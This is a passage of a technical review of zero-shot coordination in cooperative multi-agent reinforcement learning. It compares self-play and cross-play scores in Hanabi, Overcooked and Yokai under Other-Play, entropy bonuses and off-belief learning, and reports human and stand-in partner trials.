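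In one of their examples, two players earn a point if they both choose action 0 or both choose action 1. They receive the point immediately for action 0 and one step later for action 1. Swapping the two actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. It is an expected return symmetry, because the total reward is 1 either way.

In the Hanabi experiment, each agent learns its own set of these relabellings. It first trains six ordinary self-play policies and freezes them. It then swaps two of the game's 20 actions, for example "name red" and "name rank 2", and trains a network to rewrite the players' observations so that the frozen policies score well despite the swap. A high score means that the relabelled policy is another good way to play. The agent tries 64 of the 190 possible swaps, keeps the 11 best relabellings and trains with Other-Play, using them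 instead of the colour permutations. The regularised relabellings are only approximate, and they lower the scores of policies they were not trained on from about 24.0 to 23.3 on average.

Agents trained with ordinary self-play averaged 24.04 with their own copies and 4.02 in cross-play. Training with all 120 colour permutations, which are exact symmetries of the game, raised the cross-play average to 8.61, and training with the 11 learned relabellings raised it to 21.64. Self-play averages stayed above 23.7 with all three methods. The much larger gain from the learned relabellings suggests that most of the incompatibility came from something other than colour.

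The broader relabellings themselves may not explain the improvement. A partner whose observations pass through an imperfect translation also makes mistakes, which expose the learner to more positions, much as a changing partner does in k-level training. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

Muglich and colleagues also made trained agents treat colours alike by averaging each policy over its 120 recoloured versions. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) had explored this approach, as well as networks that respect colour symmetry from the start. Averaging barely affected the ordinary self-play agents, whose median cross-play score rose from 0.12 to 0.14. An average of conflicting colour codes treats colours alike but gives a partner little usable information. Agents need to learn to play without a colour code, which averaging after training does not teach them.

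The learned relabellings work less well outside Hanabi. In one layout of OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which players have different information, they raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8. But self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because play got weaker. The relabellings also cannot resolve the choice between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round game with two levers. With three levers, players who mismatch in the first round can both move to the lever nobody pulled, which makes the best rule unique. With one point per match, this rule earns 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 on average.

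### How much of the failure is colour symmetry

The three comparisons below measure how much of the difference between self-play and cross-play disappears when training includes all 120 colour permutations.

| Base method | Difference without recolouring | Difference with recolouring | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 21.5 | 8.6 | 60% |
| The same with card prediction | 6.4 | 2.0 | 69% |
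| PPO in Muglich and colleagues | 20.0 | 15.2 | 24% |

The share of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores that recolouring removes depends on the training method and on what the researchers change first, so no single percentage applies to Hanabi. The Simplified Action Decoder's gap is 21.5 points. Recolouring alone removes 12.8 points and card prediction alone removes 15.0, but adding recolouring after card prediction removes only another 4.5. The separate effects add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. This makes sense if a colour code does harm only when two agents have different versions of it and rely on it. Recolouring removes the different versions, and card prediction probably reduces the reliance.

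For the PPO agents, colour was the smaller part of the problem. After recolouring, their difference was still 15.2 points, while the learned relabellings reduced it to 2.1. The remaining incompatibility could come from arbitrary choices that are neutral between colours, such as whether to mark playable cards by colour or by rank, or from poor play in unfamiliar positions. Cross-play scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. Removing the incompatibility may not require special relabellings or a fixed base policy, since Forkel and colleagues used ordinary self-play with a larger entropy coefficient and report a higher Hanabi cross-play score between seeds than any earlier method had reached.

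## Ordinary training settings that enlarge or shrink the difference

Other-Play and off-belief learning replace part of ordinary self-play to prevent private conventions. Self-play also has many routine settings, such as the shape of the network and the amount of randomness in training, and some can change a cross-play score by more than 20 points. If a routine setting can close the gap, the failure depends on how researchers run self-play.

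In the first Hanabi experiments, separate Rainbow runs were an exception and learned nearly the same conventions. Bard and colleagues suspected that Rainbow's one-step memory was the reason. But Rainbow also chooses many actions at random early in training, and it learns the value of each move instead of adjusting a policy directly, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The released Simplified Action Decoder agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed, while the mixed group of Hu and colleagues scored 2.52. Network shape may explain part of this difference, but so may the fact that the released agent was selected for its cross-play score. Agents with identical networks can fail just as badly. The four-player agents of Forkel and colleagues averaged 0.31 in cross-play.

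### The entropy bonus

Methods that adjust a policy directly often include a small bonus for unpredictable choices, so that agents keep exploring. The bonus uses entropy, which for a player in situation $\tau$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tau)\ln\pi(a\mid\tau).$$

A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that chooses evenly among more actions has a higher entropy.

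Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ the entropy coefficient. Leaving out discounting, each training step moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_t))\right].$$

The first term raises the score, and the second spreads probability more evenly over the actions at each decision. Researchers usually keep $\alpha$ small. Forkel and colleagues report that earlier work on Overcooked used values of at most 0.1 and sometimes as low as 0.005.

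### One policy from every starting point

Suppose the policy is a table, with one adjustable number for every action in every situation a player can face. The program turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Forkel and colleagues show that training then comes to rest only where

$$\pi(a\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{Q(a\mid\tau)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b\mid\tau)/\alpha}}.$$

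Here $Q(a\mid\tau)$ is the average score after action $a$ if everyone keeps to the current policy. An action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when $\alpha$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The values $Q$ depend on what the partner does, so this equation can have several solutions. If $\alpha$ is small, two players who learn together reinforce each other's slight preferences, but if $\alpha$ is large, each player's preference produces a weaker one in the other, and the preferences die out.

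The three-action game, in which two interchangeable actions pay 2 for a match and −2 for a mismatch and a third always pays 1, shows where the change happens. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the two interchangeable actions. Action 1 is worth $4(p-q)$ more than action 2, so at rest

$$\ln\frac{p}{q}=\frac{4(p-q)}{\alpha}.$$

An even split ($p=q$) always satisfies this condition. For a small preference, the left side is about $2(p-q)/(p+q)$, so the preference can persist only if $\alpha$ is below $2(p+q)$. If both players follow the same policy, $p+q$ is about 0.55 at the threshold, which puts the threshold at about $\alpha = 1.10$. In the experiments, agents stopped breaking the tie somewhere between $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 1.2$.

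Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they consider has such a threshold. For any larger coefficient, there is exactly one resting policy, and training reaches it from every starting point. This policy is symmetry-equivariant. Relabelling it by a symmetry of the game leaves all scores unchanged, so the relabelled policy is also a resting policy and must therefore be the same one.

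The theorem applies to a policy stored as a table and trained by following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered finite steps with noisy gradient estimates, but that part of the proof contained a mistake. Forkel and colleagues have not been able to repair it and now present the claim as a conjecture. Practical training in Hanabi departs further from the theorem's assumptions because it uses a neural network instead of a table.

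The theorem also does not establish how well the resulting policy plays. As the coefficient grows, this policy approaches purely random play, and random players are perfectly compatible with each other. The result is useful only if agents can still tell good actions from bad ones when the coefficient is above the threshold.

The form of the bonus matters too. Maximum entropy training also rewards actions that lead to situations where the agent can be random later, and Forkel and colleagues show that it can have two incompatible solutions however large the coefficient is. In their example, a pair that scores 2 in the three-action game gets a second round, in which each player picks one of ten actions that score nothing. If both players choose evenly in the first round, they get 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 in entropy and reach the second round, which adds 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.61, two times in nine, for a total entropy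 of 3.22. If both pick action 1 in 90% of games and split the rest evenly between the other two actions, the total is about 4.53. Favouring action 2 gives the same total, so a larger bonus gives the players more incentive to favour one of the two actions.

### Independent PPO in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO. In the two-player game, they tried ten entropy coefficients, and 0.05 gave the best cross-play score. They then trained four new agents at 0.05, so that picking the best result from the first batch would not inflate the score.

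The table shows self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. The agents in the last column have a public-private network, whose memory receives only information that all players can see. The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Coefficient 0.01 | Higher coefficient | Higher coefficient, public-private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
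| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

With the low coefficient, cross-play scores fall almost to zero as the team grows. The higher coefficient nearly closes the gap between self-play and cross-play for two, three and four players, and lowers self-play scores by at most 0.3 points. For five players, switching to the public-private network raises the cross-play score by 2.3 points at the same coefficient. Forkel and colleagues take the remaining gaps as a sign that the threshold for larger teams is slightly above the coefficients they used.

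The best earlier cross-play scores were 24.30 for two players and 23.02 for three, both from versions of off-belief learning. When Forkel and colleagues trained off-belief agents with their own code, the agents scored 24.30 and 24.47, so much of the three-player improvement came from better training in general. Each of these training runs took over 240 hours, far longer than a two-player PPO run.

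All these scores come from greedy policies, which always take the most probable action. During training with a high coefficient, agents often choose actions they value less, and over a whole game of Hanabi these choices waste hints and lose lives. Greedy play removes these random mistakes and keeps what the agent has learned about which action is best, because under the resting-point formula the most probable action is also the one with the highest value. In the three-action game at the threshold, the players choose the safe action only 45% of the time and score 0.70 on average, but with greedy play they score 1.

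The coefficient therefore only needs to be high enough for the greedy policies to agree. In the cat and dog game with a reveal cost of 3, agents trained with coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9 still had private meanings for the light. But Alice's most probable action was to reveal the pet, so Bob never had to interpret the light.

Agents whose network remembers only the latest observation need much higher coefficients before they work together. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents struggle to tell what a partner means and have to communicate through very specialised conventions that work without memory. This complicates the usual explanation of Rainbow's consistency, which is that its short memory left it few strategies to choose from. Short memory apparently does not make runs agree by itself, and Rainbow's way of learning or exploring may have mattered more.

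Each Hanabi score rests on four or five training runs. If one run in ten produced an agent that nobody else could play with, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no such agent in four runs. The sweep over coefficients is evidence against frequent failures, since agents trained with different but similar coefficients also worked together.

The two-player result at 0.01 is less certain than the others. Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 15.45 in their main comparison but 22.78 in an appendix, for what appear to be the same settings, and they do not explain the difference. The PPO agents that Muglich and colleagues trained by ordinary self-play scored 4.02. The gap after low-entropy self-play in two-player Hanabi can evidently range from small to very large.

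### How far to trust the critic

The appendix varies a second setting, $\lambda$. PPO evaluates each action by comparing what happened afterwards with a prediction from the critic, a part of the network. With $\lambda$ at 0, PPO uses the actual result of the next step and the critic's estimate for the rest of the game. With $\lambda$ at 1, it uses the points the team actually earned. Intermediate values mix the two.

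An imperfectly trained critic may rate a red hint slightly above an equivalent blue one. Forkel and colleagues suspect that such errors push the policy toward a colour code. The table shows self-play and cross-play scores for two players, with four runs per cell.

| $\lambda$ | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
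| 0.5 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.9 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

At a coefficient of 0.05, raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 8 points in cross-play and leaves self-play almost unchanged, so self-play scores alone give no reason to prefer 0.9. A coefficient of 0.05 is therefore not enough by itself to close the gap between self-play and cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.01, the gap is only 0.4 points when $\lambda$ is 1. If both settings are high, the agents are fully compatible but play badly.

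The critic's errors cannot fully explain the gap. Training relies on the critic most when $\lambda$ is 0, yet the gap is smaller then than at 0.5. Agents trained with $\lambda$ at 0 also score about two points less in self-play, so they may have developed less elaborate codes. The cross-play scores at 0.5 and 0.8 vary so much between pairs that four runs are too few to rank the middle rows.

### When the safe coefficient is too high

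Taking the most probable action recovers a good policy only if agents rank the actions correctly while their partners are still acting randomly. The cat and dog game shows how this can fail. With a coefficient of 8, close to the threshold, the resting-point formula implies that after seeing the pet, Bob guesses correctly 71% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise takes 1 point, for an average of about 6.75 points.

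If the penalty for revealing the pet is 3 points, Alice expects a net 3.75 points from revealing it, so she prefers that to ending the game for 1 point. If the penalty is 8, she expects −1.25 and ends the game. The agents then agree with each other but score 1, while a policy that reveals the pet and always guesses correctly would score 2. Alice prefers revealing with the 8-point penalty only if Bob averages more than 9 points, which requires a coefficient below about 4. With a coefficient that low, the agents still invent a private code for the light, so no single coefficient both prevents the code and leads to the best policy without one. Forkel and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents.

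Their other example has three actions that score 3, 3 and 2 if both players choose the same one, and 0 otherwise. With a nearly random partner, the first two actions are worth about 1 each and the third about 0.67. A high entropy coefficient therefore makes the first two equally likely and the third less likely. If both players then act greedily and break the tie at random, they average 1.5, although always choosing the third action would score 2. A neural network almost never gives two actions exactly the same probability, so each greedy agent would probably settle on one of the first two, and the arbitrary choice would return after training.

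### Other tests of high entropy

Some evidence predates the theorem. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents on smaller versions of Hanabi with three and four colours. Agents trained with a coefficient of 0.05 scored significantly better with agents from other runs than those trained with 0.01. This comparison was incidental to the paper's main subject.

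In two simple Overcooked kitchens, their self-play runs tended to find the same strategy, especially with high entropy. In two kitchens that allow several solutions, cross-play scores stayed very low even with high entropy. Forkel and colleagues, by contrast, closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in all five standard kitchens. They raised the entropy coefficient as far as 0.50, five times the highest value they found in earlier Overcooked studies, which could explain the different results.

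High entropy did less well in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores remained in a game where two players must pick the same one of five cards. It nearly closed in a foraging game where two agents must stand by an apple and load it together. In OvercookedV2, it closed only after self-play scores had dropped.

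The card game resembles the game with ten equal levers, so players who treat the cards alike match one time in five, no matter how high the entropy is. Agents can do better only if they exchange information during the game. Benintendi and colleagues provide this information by letting each agent see which objects its partner is attending to.

### Yokai

High entropy fails most clearly in Yokai, a cooperative card game by Julien Griffon in which players try to group face-down cards by colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint can show several colours, and a player may put it on a card of a different colour, so hints are less reliable than in Hanabi.

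Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, built a version of the game for training agents. In its simplest form, two players sort nine cards in three colours and have four hint cards. Instead of looking at cards, a player may end the game. If the cards are not sorted, the team gets no reward. If they are, it gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one revealed but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. Playing to the end with correct hints earns 4 points, while finishing early can earn several times as much.

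The researchers let agents keep seeing the colours of cards they had already looked at, to separate coordination from memory. They trained each method with twelve seeds. The last two columns show how often the team won when a player chose to end the game early.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Early endings won, self-play | Early endings won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
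| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 90% | 75% |

High entropy helps but leaves a gap of 3.4 points. It also does worse than Other-Play here, although it beats Other-Play in Hanabi. The "plain" PPO agents also had an entropy coefficient, 0.05 compared with 0.07 for the high-entropy agents. The two groups also differed in $\lambda$, so the higher entropy coefficient may not account for all of the improvement.

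Agents often end a game with a stranger because they mistakenly believe that the cards are sorted. To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers on self-play games to predict card colours from the agents' memory. The classifiers were less accurate in games with strangers, which suggests that the agents lose track of the cards, but accuracy could also have dropped merely because these games look different from self-play games.

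With three players, the researchers raised the coefficient until self-play and cross-play scores matched. By then the agents had learned to end the game on the first turn, scoring 0.9 with any partner. An immediate win is worth 25 points, so lucky deals in about 4% of games would account for this score. Plain PPO agents scored 7.8 with their own copies and 0.2 with others. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in the two-player game, using 16 seeds per coefficient. The gap closed only when the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Ending the game early depends on trusting what the partner's moves imply, so it may look like a bad choice when the partner acts randomly, much as Alice stops revealing the pet when Bob guesses too randomly.

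Other-Play works only within a narrow range of entropy coefficients in the two-player game. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the self-play score from 3.3 to 6.6 and the cross-play score from 1.1 to 4.8, but at 0.08 both scores were close to zero. The increase to 0.05 therefore improved coordination partly by helping the agents learn the game.

The choice of symmetries also mattered. Ruhdorfer and colleagues relabelled colours, rotated the grid, or did both. Rotation alone gave a cross-play score of 4.8, the same as both together, while relabelling colours alone gave 2.1, only slightly better than plain PPO. The agents' most damaging habits probably concerned where on the table to gather the cards, and the colour permutations used in Hanabi would not have addressed those habits.

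Network architecture can determine whether agents learn Yokai at all. Adding one hidden layer to the plain PPO network lowered the self-play score from 7.5 to 4.0, the score of a pair that places every hint correctly and never ends the game early.

### Changing the code as well as the seed

Agents trained from different seeds of one program may coordinate more easily than agents from different teams, because independent teams would not write identical programs. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play in two-player Yokai, using 22 versions of the training code to produce 176 policies.

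The experiments started with three kinds of network and entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. They then varied details that two programmers might reasonably handle differently, including $\lambda$, the learning rate schedule, the starting weights, the number of hidden layers and the discount on later rewards. The eleven versions that passed the self-play cutoff all used networks with memory.

Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The second interval is probably too narrow, because the same 88 agents appear in many pairs. Still, the averages are so close that the variations can't have done much additional harm. Both are close to the 4.8 that Ruhdorfer and colleagues found for Other-Play.

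The code details that Wolski and colleagues varied often determined whether agents learned to play well, but among the agents that did, these details made little difference to which partners they could play with. They trained all the agents with Other-Play, which removes the arbitrary choices of colour and direction. Plain self-play might be more sensitive to the code, as the Hanabi results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest. Wolski and colleagues also leave open whether the result carries over to other games, to off-belief learning, or to methods that learn action values, such as Rainbow.

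## Self-play agents paired with people

Researchers have tested Hanabi agents with people in a few small trials and, more recently, with programs that imitate people. Both kinds of test can show whether agents that cooperate well with agents from other training runs also cooperate well with people.

### Twenty players from a board game club

Hu and colleagues ran the best-known trial in 2020 as part of their first Other-Play experiments. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot. The researchers told the players nothing about the bots' strategies or training.

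The self-play bot was the released Simplified Action Decoder agent, which averaged 23.99 points when paired with a copy of itself. The Other-Play bot had the best cross-play score among the agents Hu and colleagues trained with both Other-Play and card prediction.

Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, and some make a perfect score impossible. With only 20 games per bot, an unlucky set of decks could hide a real difference or create a false one. The researchers therefore used each deck once with each bot. They gave it to a different person the second time, because someone who had already seen the deck would know the cards. Each comparison therefore also reflects the difference in skill between two people, but these differences should largely cancel over the whole trial, since everyone played once with each bot. The researchers also alternated which bot came first, so that practice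 would not favour either.

| | Self-play bot | Other-Play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.15 | 15.75 |
| Standard error | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Games that ended with no lives left | 85% | 45% |
| Decks with the higher score (2 ties) | 3 | 15 |

If the bots were equally good, the probability of the Other-Play bot winning at least 15 of the 18 decided comparisons would be 0.004. If the two sets of games are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in average score is 3 to 10 points.

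Teams kept their points after a loss, but the Other-Play bot would have outscored the self-play bot even if lost games had counted as zero. The self-play bot would then have averaged at most 3.75, and the Other-Play bot about 5 or more, because its nine lost games contributed at most 24 points each to its total of 315.

The trial is good evidence that people of this skill level play better with this Other-Play bot than with this self-play bot. It is weaker evidence about the two training methods, because it tested only one agent from each. Another self-play run might have learned conventions that people find easier or harder to follow, and recruiting more people would not remove this uncertainty. The researchers also did not test an agent trained with card prediction but without Other-Play, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from Other-Play.

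No two people played together in the trial, so it is unclear how far 15.75 falls below what these players would have scored with each other. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier hand-written agent, designed to play well with people, that averaged around 15 points with them. Their own bot reached a similar score without human data, but the two studies had different players.

### Scores and preferences

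Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied human partners in the cooking game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Fukushima and colleagues summarise the result as self-play agents failing with people. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate people, then trained an agent to be a good partner for that model. Their result applies to the self-play settings of the time. Forkel and colleagues have since closed the gap between seeds in the standard kitchens by using much higher entropy coefficients.

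An Overcooked score is an imperfect measure of coordination, since a fast agent may be able to do much of the cooking alone. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a trial that limited agents to human speed and asked participants about workload, trust and satisfaction.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared learned and rule-based Hanabi partners. According to Fukushima and colleagues, people preferred the rule-based partners although the scores were similar. One possible reason is that people react strongly to obvious mistakes. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites earlier research in which people gave lower ratings to Hanabi agents that threw away playable cards or wasted lives. A learned agent can make such moves and still score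 well on average.

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 recorded games between people and three hand-written agents. Two choose hints by reasoning about what the person will do next, while the third, Outer, simply gives informative hints. Judging by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing with each agent. But people failed on 34.4% of their plays with Outer and on as few as 14.4% with the other agents. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with different agents.

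People therefore seem to rely on a partner's hints having a purpose, and they fail more often when the partner chooses hints without considering how people will respond. An agent that takes every hint literally may avoid private codes but still be a poor partner for people.

### Stand-ins built from recorded games

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial players to replace human ones. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players learn a published system called the H-Group conventions. These include an agreed position for the next card to discard and ways to warn a partner that the card there is worth keeping.

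The researchers first trained networks with memory on recorded games to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen. These imitators were fragile, because a small mistake could lead to positions that rarely occur in the recorded games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two two-player imitators lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the two three-player imitators did so in 76% and 66%.

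The researchers then improved the imitators with self-play, adding a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. Training minimised

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+w\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{imitator}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{stand-in}}).$$

The first term is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as the policy improves. The second term measures how much the stand-in's move probabilities differ from the imitator's and is zero when they are the same. The weight $w$ was 0.2 or 0.3 for two players and lower for three. The finished stand-ins lost all their lives in fewer than 1 in 250 games. The two-player stand-ins averaged scores of 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves.

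Without the penalty, self-play quickly undid what the imitators had learned. One three-player imitator averaged 7.19 with its own copies but 18.92 with two stand-ins. After self-play, it averaged 3.99 with copies and 6.93 with two stand-ins. The training had not converged, so some of this loss reflects weak play, but starting from human conventions was evidently not enough to preserve them.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the stand-ins still resembled people. The two-player stand-ins each correctly predicted 63% of moves in games they had not seen, three and eight percentage points less, respectively, than the imitators they came from. When they had a token available, they gave hints 45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47% in the human games. Similar rates don't show that the hints mean the same thing, since two players with opposite conventions could hint equally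 often. The stand-ins also scored well with the imitators, which is better evidence of shared conventions, although the stand-ins and imitators come from the same data.

The researchers have not yet tested the stand-ins with live players, which they describe as the ultimate validation. The stand-ins represent a community of strong players who study conventions, unlike the members of the board game club. The two-player data apparently contain no lost games, since a lost game counts as zero and the lowest score is 1. The stand-ins may therefore have learned little about how people respond when a partnership goes badly wrong.

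Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitator on 1,700 of the challenge's published games to see what imitation preserves. It learned to play a card right after a colour hint, as people do, but apparently lost the convention in which a hint about one card signals that the partner should play another. In situations where this convention applies, the imitator's convention gap was −5.7 points, compared with 40 to 49 for the people in the published games. However, its partner was a level 5 off-belief agent, which rarely uses this convention, so the imitator may have learned the convention despite the negative gap. The challenge's stand-ins learned from about 60 times as many games and had further training, so they may have kept more of the human conventions.

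### How agents score with the stand-ins

Entrants to the challenge register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' server. A team that loses its last life scores zero. The organisers' first results include agents trained without human data and agents that learned from the small set of published games.

| Method | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
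|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Agent trained with 36 self-play agents and their earlier versions | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitator improved by self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
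| Imitator alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

In two-player games, the ordinary self-play agent scored less than half as much as the off-belief learning agent, which also used no human data. An agent that knows the stand-ins' conventions can do almost as well as the stand-ins themselves. One trained to partner an imitator of the full dataset averaged 22.59 with them, so the stand-ins were not simply difficult partners.

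The Other-Play agent had a median score of 19 but a mean of only 13.91. It scored 19 or more in at least half of its games, so the lower half averaged at most about 8.8. It probably played many games well and lost many others outright, which would fit some conventions matching and others clashing.

The self-play and Other-Play agents had networks without memory. Forkel and colleagues found that such agents need much higher entropy coefficients to cooperate with agents from other training runs, so these agents may be weak examples of their methods. The Other-Play agent was a new implementation, not the bot from the 2020 trial. The self-play result comes from a single seed, and another seed could have matched the stand-ins' conventions better or worse. The scores cannot be compared with the trial's 9.15 and 15.75 because teams in the trial kept their points after a loss.

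The organisers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, over 100 games per setting. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. In three-player games, the description made little difference, with averages of 14.38 without it and 14.62 with it. These initial results are the only ones listed in a draft blog post for the challenge (AH2AC2), and the official leaderboard may contain later entries.

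### From cross-play to people

Hu and colleagues consider high cross-play necessary for playing well with people. They argue that if agents from the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with partners shaped by a different process. To test this argument with the model from the lever games, suppose a share $p_h$ of training runs end in the convention that people use. An agent then matches people with probability $p_h$, and two agents both end in that convention with probability $p_h^2$, so they match each other at least that often. If 90% of agents match people, at least 81% of pairs of agents match each other, so success with people implies fairly good cross-play. High cross-play does not imply success with people, because agents that all learn the same convention always match each other but never match people who use a different one.

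Outside this model, good cross-play is not strictly necessary for playing well with people. People can adapt, so a person might learn to play with two agents that cannot play with each other. A single agent can also match human conventions by luck, even if most agents trained with the same method do not.

In the 2020 trial, high cross-play scores did not guarantee high scores with people. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed but 9.15 with people, even though the score with people included points from lost games. Agents trained with Other-Play and card prediction averaged 22.07 in cross-play, only about a point more than the self-play bot, yet the Other-Play bot scored 6.6 points more with people. The one-point difference is approximate because the two cross-play figures come from different sets of partners. Hu and colleagues also had the impression, which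 they did not test in a trial, that their two populations of four agents were hard for people to play with, although agents from different populations averaged about 20 together.

Agents trained with the same method can agree because the method favours certain habits. Other-Play agents, for example, usually mark playable cards with rank hints, while off-belief agents mark them with colour hints, much as hanab.live players do. This similarity to human players may partly explain why the off-belief agent did so well with the stand-ins, which were trained on human games. Its score of 21.04 with them was still 2.7 points below the 23.76 that level 4 agents averaged in cross-play.

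Cross-play cannot reveal that all the agents lack a convention people use. In Fukushima and Puphal's data, people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card in 2.64% of their plays, compared with 0.28% for level 5 off-belief agents. Two such agents can score well without this signal, but a person may expect a partner to understand it. Using different code for each agent, as Wolski and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because all the agents still come from one method.

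The high-entropy agents of Forkel and colleagues averaged 24.45 in two-player cross-play, more than the off-belief agents, but the main experiments pair them only with other trained agents. No test with people or with the challenge's stand-ins appears to have been published. Forkel and colleagues' theorem explains why agents from separate runs can reach the same policy, but it does not show that people would find that policy natural. The agents score about 3.5 points more than level 1 off-belief agents, which play without conventions, so they probably rely on conventions of their own. Playing 1,000 games with the stand-ins would give a first indication of whether those conventions resemble the ones people use.

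## Other tasks and language-model agents

Hanabi's hidden cards and scarce hints encourage private codes, but the standard version of the cooking game Overcooked has neither. Two cooks share a kitchen on a grid, carry ingredients to a pot and deliver the soup for a joint reward. Both can see the whole kitchen at every step. Agents from separate training runs still often fail when paired, so the cause may be something other than a misread signal.

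### Unfamiliar situations

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons for a low cross-play score: weak play, unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions. Its Button Game isolates the effect of unfamiliar situations.

In this variant of the cat and dog game, Alice presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0, and each button controls two light bulbs. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. An even-numbered bulb always means cat, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses.

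Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each with an Alice and a Bob, by self-play. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs, because each Bob had learned the meanings of only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. Someone reading only the score matrix could mistake this failure for a clash of conventions, but the rules of the game fix what every bulb means.

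### Training from other agents' kitchens

To find out which explanation fits Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more with extra starting states. The extra states came from a cycle that they ran ten times:

1. Every agent plays some games with every other agent.
2. The program stores every tenth state of those games.
3. Each agent returns to self-play, but its training games now start from randomly chosen stored states.

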